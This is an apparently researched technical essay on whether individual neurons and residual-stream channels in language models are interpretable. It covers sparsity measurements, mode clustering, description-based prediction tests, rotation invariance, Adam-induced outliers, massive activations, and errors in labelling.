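More importantly, he claims that a neuron's jobs go together because each developed from an earlier one. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find no apparent connection between the spelling pattern and the phrase. Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization and compares it to a branch putting out smaller branches.

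Under superposition, by contrast, a researcher who knew one of a neuron's concepts could infer almost nothing about the others. Researchers can compare the two accounts by following neurons through training. Cammarata did this by retraining InceptionV1, the image model with the car circuit, and tracking the neurons he found hardest to read. As training went on, these neurons expanded to concepts sensibly related to the ones they already responded to.

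People are good at finding connections, which weakens this evidence. A chain of small steps can lead from "do it yourself" to hammers, and from hammers to auctions or sharks. A fairer test would show raters the true histories of some neurons alongside false histories that combine stages from different neurons, and ask which are real. If raters can't tell them apart, the sense of relatedness comes from the raters. inneratom-ai, who replied to Cammarata in November, has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

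Image models provide firmer evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata updated the architecture with later techniques for helping deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. If the same number of neurons can be easy to interpret in a better design, a shortage of neurons cannot explain why the original ones were not. But the pressure for concepts to share neurons could be much greater in language models, because they have to deal with nearly everything people write about, while an image classifier has to tell apart about a thousand classes.

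Theory gives a partial reason to expect readable neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that when each input comes from a few distinct causes and activations cannot be negative, individual neurons match the causes in the statistically best code. Activations in Qwen and Llama can be strongly negative, so the proof does not apply directly to their neurons, though it might apply to something like each neuron's positive and negative poles taken separately.

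### How many neurons matter at once

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. For each token, the router in a layer chooses experts with 4,096 neurons in total. In every layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of these activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%.

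Most neuron activity on a given token thus has little effect on the average prediction. If weak activations can mostly be ignored, raters who tried to explain them in earlier studies were working with something close to noise, and the low scores in those studies are weaker evidence about what the neurons do. Yet the model is still much less sparse than the sparsest designs. It needed about 8% of the neurons in its chosen experts, about 80 times the share that Korznikov and colleagues' TinyStories model uses.

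Tigges and colleagues' figure of 92.2% also excludes the one shared expert in each layer, which is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under their rule rose from about 8% to 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

In every dense model family that inneratom-ai tested, including Gemma 3, the number of neurons needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9% grows with model size, even though the share of neurons needed falls.

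| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the increase may come from how it is measured. A larger model has a lower loss to begin with, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute amount and the test is somewhat stricter, but that is unlikely to account for a factor of twenty. The increase does not contradict the claim that each neuron has a readable meaning, because the number of neurons involved does not affect how clear each one is. It does weaken the hope that readable neurons make a model's behaviour easy to follow, since nobody can go through 286,000 labels for one token, however good the labels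 are.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's filtering can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other such models, inneratom-ai found that the neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router had sent to their expert. Grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those two models came from sorting the text beforehand. The finding may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on which token is being routed. If Cammarata's report of similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models holds up, it would answer this objection better than any of the sparsity figures.

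### Sorting a neuron's firings into modes

Two pieces of text can look unrelated and still activate a neuron for the same reason. Tigges and colleagues therefore classify a neuron's strong activations by the computation around them. For each activation, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and they call the result a subcircuit. They then cluster the subcircuits and call each cluster a mode. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

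Most of the neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a short description can cover the few things such a neuron does.

This method examines what a neuron is for rather than what activates it, and the two can differ. A neuron that fires on two unrelated subjects might have one mode if the same later neurons use it in both cases, or two if the clustering gives more weight to the earlier neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead groups the activating text by meaning, and splits single neurons of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into several clusters. One neuron, for example, has separate clusters for causes in context and for the use of prepositions. A neuron's number of modes can therefore differ from its number of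 meanings, and both depend on where one draws the boundary of a concept.

A clustering method will also produce clusters from almost anything, so the number of modes needs something to compare it with. Interpretability has a poor record here. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point to reports that several popular methods, including probes and SAEs, give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.)

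Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline. A random direction is an arbitrary weighted mixture of a layer's neurons. One can compute its activation on any text and analyse the cases where it is strongest, as one would for a neuron. If random directions had as few modes as neurons, the low count would come from the method or the text, not from anything special about neurons.

Random directions are a demanding baseline because each one inherits some structure from the neurons it combines. Activations are very uneven, so a mixture of thousands of neurons can reach its highest values when just one of them is extremely active. The text that activates the mixture most would then look like that neuron's text, and the mixture would seem to have a meaning. For a real neuron, one meaning should cover most of the strong activations, while a mixture's strong activations come from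 different neurons at different times. The size of the gap between neurons and mixtures is therefore more informative than the share of neurons with one mode.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways and reported headline results for three of the tests.

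In the detection test, a judge model reads the description and decides whether the neuron will fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which makes the test fairly easy. For a Colorado neuron, "places in the American West" would do almost as well as "Colorado", because a random passage is seldom about either. An accurate judge can also raise many false alarms. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it does and when it doesn't, the neuron will fire strongly in only about 2% of the passages the judge picks.

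Simulation is a stricter test of a description. The researchers ablate the neuron, which worsens the model's predictions, and then substitute activations that a model has predicted token by token from the description. On average, the simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable increase in loss. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that were recoverable, they would recover about 0.058. A vague description would score poorly because the test requires the right activation strength at the right word. However, the result covers only strong activations.

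Finally, the agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because a label that only summarised the known examples would not necessarily help the agents write stronger ones.

It also partly answers a reply by testingthewaters (2026), *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, which argues that everything depends on which documents researchers sample. Interpretability is most useful for anticipating behaviour nobody expected, so descriptions should hold on unusual text. A neuron labelled "Colorado" might do something quite different in gibberish, for example. The post suggests sampling gibberish, random sequences with a pattern that the model must learn from the prompt, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training.

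The agents' text was new, so the descriptions are not tied to one corpus. Because the agents wrote it to fit the descriptions, however, it can confirm that a neuron fires on what its label says but will rarely show that the neuron also fires on something else. The reply offers no evidence that neurons behave differently on unusual text. It does name tests that the theory could easily fail, and passing them would support the theory more than a higher score on ordinary documents would.

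The case also covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. These make up 6% of its activations. They found that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the better a description fits it. They justify setting aside the other 94% by arguing that removing weak activations has little effect.

That answer is mostly convincing for average text, but it relies on two different definitions of "strong". The ablation compares neurons with one another on a single token and keeps the top 7.8%, while the percentiles compare a single neuron's activations across tokens. If both apply to the same data, at least 1.8 of the 7.8 percentage points must lie outside the range where the descriptions work best, so the descriptions may fit nearly a quarter of the retained activations less well. A small average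 loss can also hide a large effect on a few predictions, which may matter to someone checking a model for rare, harmful behaviour.

### Reading what a neuron writes

A neuron's output is simpler than its input because its output weights, w, stay the same whatever makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap use this to label neurons by their outputs.

They read the vector with the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, the tool estimates how small changes in the residual stream affect what comes later, and averages these effects over many positions in text. The result is a fixed linear map that turns a direction in the stream into a list of words.

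In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the text that activates the neuron does not mention John. The neuron looks like a mixture of hacking and the Bible if we consider only its inputs, but its output is easy to understand because it promotes the same word in both cases. Such neurons could partly explain why neurons got a reputation for being hard to interpret when researchers looked only at activating text.

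Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%, although it sounds like a stronger result. The neuron for "John" passes because it adds only one thing, even though the two Johns share nothing but a name. This neuron would not reveal whether the model was representing hacking. In terms of the four claims, it may be specific to "the next word is John" but is clearly not specific to either person.

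Flaws in the J-lens also limit the result. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some positions in the J-lens average are very noisy and distort it, and they propose an improved version that mostly discards them. Some neurons also do things other than promote words. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on neurons that regulate how confident a prediction is. A list of words would summarize such a neuron poorly, and a neuron that does promote words could have a second function like this that goes unnoticed.

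Still, the labels are good enough to be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching by keyword or similarity, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. If the labels were mostly wrong, neurons chosen by them should not have performed this well. But these experiments tested only the best neurons for a purpose, and a model could contain many such neurons even if nobody could use most of the others.

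### What sparse training would still add

Even if most neurons in ordinary models have one main function, a person could know what a neuron responds to and what it writes without knowing how the model gets from one neuron to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron in the first layer writes to all 4,096 residual channels, which connect it directly to each of about 444,000 neurons in later layers.

Many of these connections are probably interference weights. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, many connections between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also went unused, even over millions of tokens. Someone reading the weights would mistake such a connection for part of the mechanism. Better labels would make odd connections easier to spot, but an odd connection may also be real and simply unexpected.

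Arora and colleagues still needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness on the agreement task, starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. The string-closing circuit in the weight-sparse model has nine edges. These numbers come from different tasks and models, and they count different things, since Arora's connections run from neuron to neuron at particular tokens. But it is hard to explain a gap of four orders of magnitude by these differences alone. Arora's connections also depend on the prompt, because the method freezes attention and gates at their values for that text, whereas an edge in the weight-sparse model is a weight that stays the same for every input.

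Weight-sparse training may also make residual channels readable. The 2026 evidence on ordinary models doesn't show that their channels are already readable, because it is almost entirely about neurons. The little evidence on channels suggests that they are poor units in a dense model. The hundredfold difference that Arora and colleagues found was between neurons and the MLP's output, and each coordinate of that output is what the MLP writes to one residual channel.

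Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this difference. She thinks typical models store extra features as overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their neurons, because the stream needs more compression and overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. She also cites a method that breaks a model's MLP weights into components and finds fewer active components than neurons, which would leave little reason for features to share neurons. Her view reconciles readable neurons with the interference that Turner and colleagues found. If it is right, the channels of a dense model will stay hard to read even if tools for reading neurons improve.

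Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* appears to disagree about the residual stream. It reports that individual dimensions of ordinary models already carry meaning in their signs, without further training. But it defines a feature as a subset of dimensions with a consistent pattern of signs, so a reader has to check many channels to identify one concept, whereas in the weight-sparse model a single channel is enough to tell which kind of quote opened the string.

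## Whether a residual channel can have a meaning of its own

The quote-type unit in OpenAI's sparse model is a residual channel, and an ordinary residual stream, unlike a layer of neurons, has no privileged basis. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). But rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU is applied. Blocks only read the residual stream through weight matrices and add to it, so changing the matrices can cancel a rotation of the stream.

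### Rotating the residual stream

Let x be the stream at one token, a column of d numbers. With the rescaling step included, an MLP block computes

x′ = x + W_out σ(W_in N(x))

In most current models the rescaling is RMSNorm, N(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Now let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ = I and ‖Qx‖ = ‖x‖. Replace x by Qx, W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by Q W_out. Since Q preserves length,

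N(Qx) = √d · Qx / ‖x‖ = Q N(x)

and the neurons receive W_in QᵀQ N(x) = W_in N(x), exactly as before. They fire as before, and the block adds Q W_out σ(W_in N(x)), so the new stream is Qx′. The same holds for attention, whose queries, keys and values are also linear reads. If the embeddings are rotated by Q and the final output matrix by Qᵀ, the network makes the same predictions on every text, although each channel now holds a mixture of the old ones.

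Many models also multiply each channel by a learned gain after RMSNorm. If the gains are unequal, their diagonal matrix Γ generally does not commute with a rotation Q (ΓQ ≠ QΓ). But a linear read always follows, and W_in(ΓN(x)) = (W_inΓ)N(x), so *QuaRot* (2024) folds the gains into the read's weights before rotating. LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the average of the channels. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all channels are equal.

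Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, showed that neighbouring weights can absorb this subtraction too. They used the rotation to line up the least important directions with channels, then deleted those channels to compress the model. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

Suppose a label fits channel 83 of a dense model. A rotated copy of the model makes identical predictions, but the label no longer fits channel 83 of the copy. The model's predictions therefore don't determine what a channel means, and any meaning must come from how training set the coordinates. Channels need not mean anything, but they still might, because training may favour some coordinates over others.

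### What sparse weights change

A rotation preserves a network's predictions but not its number of nonzero weights. A neuron that reads only the first of two channels has the read vector (1, 0), which has one nonzero entry. A 45-degree rotation turns this into (0.71, 0.71), which has two. In a stream of 2,048 channels, a random rotation would turn that one nonzero weight into 2,048. If a model can keep only one weight in a thousand, its training rule would delete most of the new weights at the next step. The only rotations that always preserve the count are those that reorder channels or flip their signs. So the axes of a weight-sparse model are not arbitrary, although the numbering and signs of its channels are.

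Sparsity favours channels that take few weights to write and read, and these may not match human concepts. If every later neuron needed the sum of two concepts, training would favour a channel that held the sum, even if people had no word for it, because each neuron could then read the sum with one weight instead of two.

Gao and colleagues also keep only the largest quarter of the values that each block reads from the stream or writes to it. Like ReLU, this nonlinearity depends on the axes. For example, a rule that keeps only the larger of two values turns (3, 1) into (3, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 2.83), which the rule turns into (0, 2.83), and rotating back gives (2, 2). The reads and writes in these models would therefore have a privileged basis even if all the weights were nonzero. They also chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm so that zero would have a special meaning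 in the stream, since LayerNorm subtracts an average, which would turn zeros into other numbers.

### Large values in dense models

If dense models had no preferred axes, a strong feature would be spread over all d channels, with about 1/√d of its size in each. In practice, a few channels of large language models have values up to 20 times larger than those of any other channel. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 channels had at least one value beyond ±6 on their test text.

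They measured the effect with kurtosis, which shows how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme ones. For the channels x_i of one token's vector, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = E[(x_i − μ)⁴] / (E[(x_i − μ)²])²

The coordinates of a random direction behave like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with one nonzero entry out of 2,048 has a kurtosis of about 2,000. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and a random rotation brought it almost exactly to 3. A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, since the features themselves could follow a bell curve.

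Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes.

- They replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all channels. The extreme values remained.
- They rotated the weights of a trained model. The loss hardly changed, so the model did not depend on how computers round numbers in particular coordinates.
- They trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models predicted text as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3. When all the blocks shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks worked in.

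This left the Adam optimiser as the most likely cause, though Elhage and colleagues did not consider the question settled. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which measure how steeply the loss changes with the weight. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Ignoring step size, ordinary gradient descent moves along (3, 1), while Adam's first step is (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83) and Adam's step is again (1, 1), which becomes (1.41, 0) when rotated back. Rotating the weights, training with Adam and rotating back therefore follows a different path from training without the rotation. The forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* points out that gradient descent produces the same model either way.

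Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that the only rotations that never affect Adam are those that reorder coordinates or flip signs. These are also the only rotations that always preserve the number of nonzero weights. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys within each attention head. The pairs stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%. The experiment concerns rotations inside heads, but the same reasoning applies to the residual stream.

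*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and compared optimisers, including their own OrthoAdam, which does Adam's calculations in randomly rotated coordinates. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
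| RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's update | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

Models trained with OrthoAdam predicted text almost as well as models trained with Adam, and they didn't favour any channels. But these models also used a single gain for all channels and a modified form of attention. Giving each channel its own gain raised the kurtosis of their activations to 381, and restoring ordinary attention instead raised it to 323. Adam is therefore a cause of the extreme values but not the only one.

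The result also holds in larger models. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens with Muon, an optimiser that does not favour particular coordinates. They also used a single gain for all channels and a learned projection of the embeddings. The model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. Someone who labels the channels of a dense model may therefore be relying on a side effect of its training.

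### Channels that stand out without a concept

Extreme values come in at least two kinds. An outlier dimension is a channel with unusually large values at many tokens. Massive activations are far larger but occur at only a few tokens, usually including the first. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), these activations are largely the same whatever the text.

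Experiments by Kaul and colleagues suggest that extreme activations at the first token have a different cause from those at other tokens. Attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, and models tend to put the surplus on the first token. When the researchers let heads attend to nothing, kurtosis fell from 515 to 175 at the first token but stayed at about 140 elsewhere. Using OrthoAdam alone reduced kurtosis only to 446 at the first token but to 20 elsewhere.

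Massive activations can be useful without representing anything in the text. Suppose one channel has the value 1,000 and the other 2,047 have values around 1. After RMSNorm, the large channel is at about 45 and the others are at about 0.05, so any information they held about the token is almost gone. Later blocks therefore receive nearly the same vector for every text. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) compare such vectors to extra model parameters, which attention heads can use to absorb surplus attention. They found that one or two early blocks write the massive activations and a few late blocks cancel them. The channels involved rise together in nearly fixed proportions, so none of them carries the signal alone.

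A single channel can nevertheless trigger massive activations. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B on sequences of random tokens. In one example, channel 894 had a value of 8.8 at the first token in the input to the second layer's MLP, while every other channel had an absolute value below 2. They then gave that MLP random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they put the vector's largest value in channel 894, but not when they put it in channel 0 or 1742. For large values, nearly all of the response passes through a single neuron.

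Channel 894 therefore has a function of its own at that point in a dense model. One could label it "first token", which is a human concept, but the label would give no information about the text's content. Some outlier dimensions may be more closely related to language. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which outlier dimensions in the last layer help predict frequent tokens. Kaul and colleagues, however, found the same outlier channels on every input and suspect that they match no meaningful feature.

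The channels that carry massive activations also differ between training runs. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three Pythia-410m models that differed only in random seed. The three largest channels were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. These differences are not evidence that the channels are meaningless, because nothing in training favors one channel number over another, and even a channel that clearly represented quote type would change number between runs. A better reason to doubt that the channels stand for concepts is that the largest three stayed the same across ten unrelated passages.

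Researchers disagree about what massive activations do. McClendon and colleagues build on an account in which these activations weaken the training signal that accumulates at the first token. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) argues that they move a token's vector away from the points where the network's nonlinearities switch, which makes the network's output vary less around that input. On either account, a channel can be important and easy to spot without representing a concept.

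### Kurtosis in sparse models

Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the residual stream in the weight-sparse models rises as they remove more weights. One would expect this if scarce connections tie features to individual channels. Adam alone is unlikely to explain the trend, because their method uses AdamW at every level of sparsity.

Kurtosis does not distinguish a residual stream whose active channels each stand for a concept from one with a single massive activation. If 20 of 2,048 channels are equally active and each stands for a concept, the kurtosis is about 100. One huge channel that stands for nothing can raise it to about 2,000. This may be a problem in practice. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected representation for making predictions. Massive activations formed there too, and pressure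 to make that representation sparse made them larger.

Some of the OpenAI models have an attention sink, which removes one reason for massive activations. The bracket-counting model has one, but the string-closing model does not. A better measure would leave out the first token and subtract each channel's average before computing kurtosis. This would remove values that hardly change with the text and keep channels that switch on and off.

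Gao and colleagues also offer some direct evidence on typical channels. After removing dead nodes, they chose a few reads of the residual stream at random and displayed the text around high and low activations. They call these reads "somewhat interpretable", a weaker claim than they make for their hand-picked examples. They give no scores and no comparison with random directions. To make that comparison, one could rotate the stream at random and have the same people rate the original and rotated coordinates without knowing which were which. If the original channels did no better, sparsity would not have made the axes meaningful.

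### One channel across several layers

Even a channel that has a clear meaning in one layer may not keep it in later layers. A neuron always writes in the same direction, but any block can write to a given residual channel, so later blocks could reuse it for something else. Weight sparsity discourages this somewhat, because erasing the old value would also require connections.

Gao and colleagues used channel 1249 to test whether a residual channel can have a meaning of its own. In the circuit for closing nested lists, this channel holds the average number of opening brackets. Attention blocks in layers 2 and 3 both write to it, and their writes are highly correlated, both on the task and on general code. When the researchers replaced the layer 3 write with a linear function of the layer 2 write, the loss on general code rose by 0.0007 nats per token (nats are the units of loss with natural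 logarithms). When they set the layer 3 write to zero, the loss rose by 0.004.

The linear replacement avoided about 82% of the damage, so the second write seems mostly to strengthen the first. The attention heads support this reading. One head in layer 3 averages brackets in essentially the same way as the head in layer 2, and another copies the earlier result.

However, comparing against zeroing may overstate how well the linear function replaces the write. Zeroing removes the write's average as well as its variation, and a linear function with a constant term could restore that average without using any information from layer 2. Mean ablation would show how much of the 82% comes from this. The remaining loss increase of 0.0007 nats is also not negligible in these models, since it is nearly five times the increase from zeroing the query in the string-closing circuit. If it all came from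 one token in a thousand, the loss on those tokens would rise by 0.7 nats, enough to halve the probability of the right answer. The test therefore makes it unlikely that a second, unrelated meaning in layer 3 accounts for most of the write's effect, but it does not rule out such a meaning on rare text, and it does not cover later layers.

### Reads, writes and the channel itself

The test on channel 1249 compares two writes, but the channel's value is the sum of all the writes so far. Suppose layer 10 adds +1 to a channel inside double-quoted strings, and earlier blocks have already added −1.5 for some other reason. Layer 10's write fits the label "inside a double-quoted string", but the channel's value is −0.5.

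The value a block reads from a channel can also differ from the value in the channel. RMSNorm divides each channel by the root mean square of the whole vector, so in a stream of 2,048 channels, a value of 2 becomes 1.81 if the vector's length is 50 and 0.91 if it is 100. The OpenAI models then set this value to zero unless it is among the largest quarter. A block can therefore read zero from a clearly active channel because other channels are more active.

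These differences affect how to interpret the published labels. In the well-known quote-type example, the label for channel 83 describes what the layer 10 attention block writes to the channel, not the channel's total value. When Gao and colleagues edited a dense model through a bridge, they had to correct for scale because the bridge works on the residual stream while their labels apply to reads. Neuronpedia has public pages that show a residual channel's activity at a chosen layer of the sparse model Gao and colleagues released. A label for one block's write may still be right even if the channel's activity on those pages does not fit it.

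## Whether a description fits all of a unit's activity

Most labels for units start from a list of the texts on which the unit is most active. A person or a language model looks for something these texts share and names it. This method produces many wrong labels because the list leaves out texts where the unit is only moderately active and texts where the concept appears but the unit is inactive. Without those texts, nobody can tell whether the unit is active every time the concept appears, or whether it is active only then.

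### One unit, three apparent concepts

BERT, a language model from 2018, places a special token at the start of its input. Researchers often use the last layer's vector at this token as a summary of the whole sentence. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 coordinates of that vector. They call the coordinates neurons, but these are closer to residual channels than to MLP neurons.

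A researcher who looked at only one of three datasets could have labeled coordinate 221 confidently, but each dataset suggested a different label. Among about 164,000 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples reported historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking out small objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

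Other coordinates behaved the same way, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text. Two annotators judged each list of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active for a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Most active for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
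| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

In about half of the lists of random sentences, at least one annotator saw a pattern, so a person labeling units while working alone will sometimes find a concept where there is none. The coordinates also did no better than random directions. One would expect this in a dense model's residual stream, because an ordinary architecture gives it no preferred axes.

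Top examples for coordinates and random directions still had much more in common than random sentences did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. Going far enough in almost any direction leads to a cluster of similar sentences, and which cluster is furthest out depends on the collection. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. But the effect persisted when the researchers removed the furthest 1% or 10%, so a few outliers can't fully explain it.

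These results come from one vector in one dense model. Descriptions may fit MLP neurons or the channels of a sparse model better, but a list of top examples can't show whether they do, because the list for a random direction looks equally convincing.

### Looking beyond the strongest examples

One remedy is to sort all tokens by the unit's activation and look at examples from several levels. Gao and colleagues did this for the quote-type unit in the string-closing circuit. This unit, named 10.attn.resid_delta.83 in their code, is the amount that the layer 10 attention block adds to residual channel 83. The researchers drew documents from the entire training distribution and displayed the unit's activity at the top and bottom 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The sign of the unit's activation corresponded to the type of quote in these documents too.

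General code was a much better check than the task prompts alone would have been. Every prompt in the string-closing task contains a string that needs closing, so a unit that tracked, say, function-call arguments could look like one that tracks strings. To fit the description in general code, the unit also has to stay near zero across long stretches without any string.

This check is still informal, and a few excerpts at each level can't rule out a moderate error rate. Even if ten random examples all fit the label, up to about a quarter of the activations at that level might not. Sampling by activation is also a poor way to find strings that the unit misses. Suppose double-quoted strings make up 10% of the tokens and the unit stays near zero on 5% of those. The missed tokens would be 0.5% of the corpus, scattered among the far more numerous tokens outside strings, and examples from the middle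 of the activation range would hardly ever include them.

Researchers could easily check this label on every token without human judgement, because a program can mark every string in a Python file and they could compare those marks with the unit's activation. Gao and colleagues show examples instead. The unit is good evidence that a residual channel can represent one concept across ordinary code, but because they cherry-picked it, it can't be used to estimate how many channels do.

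Another basic precaution is to test a label on text that wasn't used to choose it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) recommend this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* because a label written to fit certain examples will tend to fit them. But new text from the same source would not have exposed the problem with coordinate 221, because more Quora questions would also have asked about songs. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several collections. The OpenAI models' entire training distribution is a single collection, Python written by two versions of GPT-4, so Python written by people would be a natural second one.

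Some errors show up only on near misses, which are texts that resemble the concept without being examples of it, or that contain it in an unusual form. EleutherAI, a research organisation, illustrates two such errors with a feature like the "don't stop" neuron that Leo Gao found in GPT-2. The feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Random text would rarely expose either mistake because most of it doesn't contain "stop", so a tester would have to look for phrases such as "bus stop" and "won't stop". For a double-quote unit, useful near misses would include a quotation mark in a code comment, an apostrophe inside a double-quoted string and a string that runs over several lines.

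Researchers can also try to show that a label is wrong by writing counterexamples, texts meant to make the unit fire without the concept or leave it silent when the concept is present. The best example from a sparse model is the stray bracket that Gao and colleagues put in a comment, which they knew to try because they understood the circuit. When the circuit is unknown, a language model can propose counterexamples. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that revising labels based on the neurons' responses to such texts raised the labels' scores. The texts from the agents of Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, could do little more than confirm a label.

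### Two opposite errors

Precision and recall measure how well a unit matches a concept. Precision is the share of the unit's firings that fall on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's tokens on which the unit fires. High recall corresponds to sensitivity, the first claim about a unit and a concept, and high precision corresponds to specificity, the second claim.

When a concept is rare, a test can give a nearly perfect score to a unit with very low precision or very low recall. For example, a concept might occur in 10,000 of a million tokens. Unit A might fire on 9,000 of those 10,000 tokens and on 19,800 others. Unit B might fire on only 1,000 of the 10,000 and on no other tokens.

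| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 31% | 100% |
| Recall | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy, test balanced by concept | 94% | 55% |
| Accuracy, test balanced by firing | 66% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

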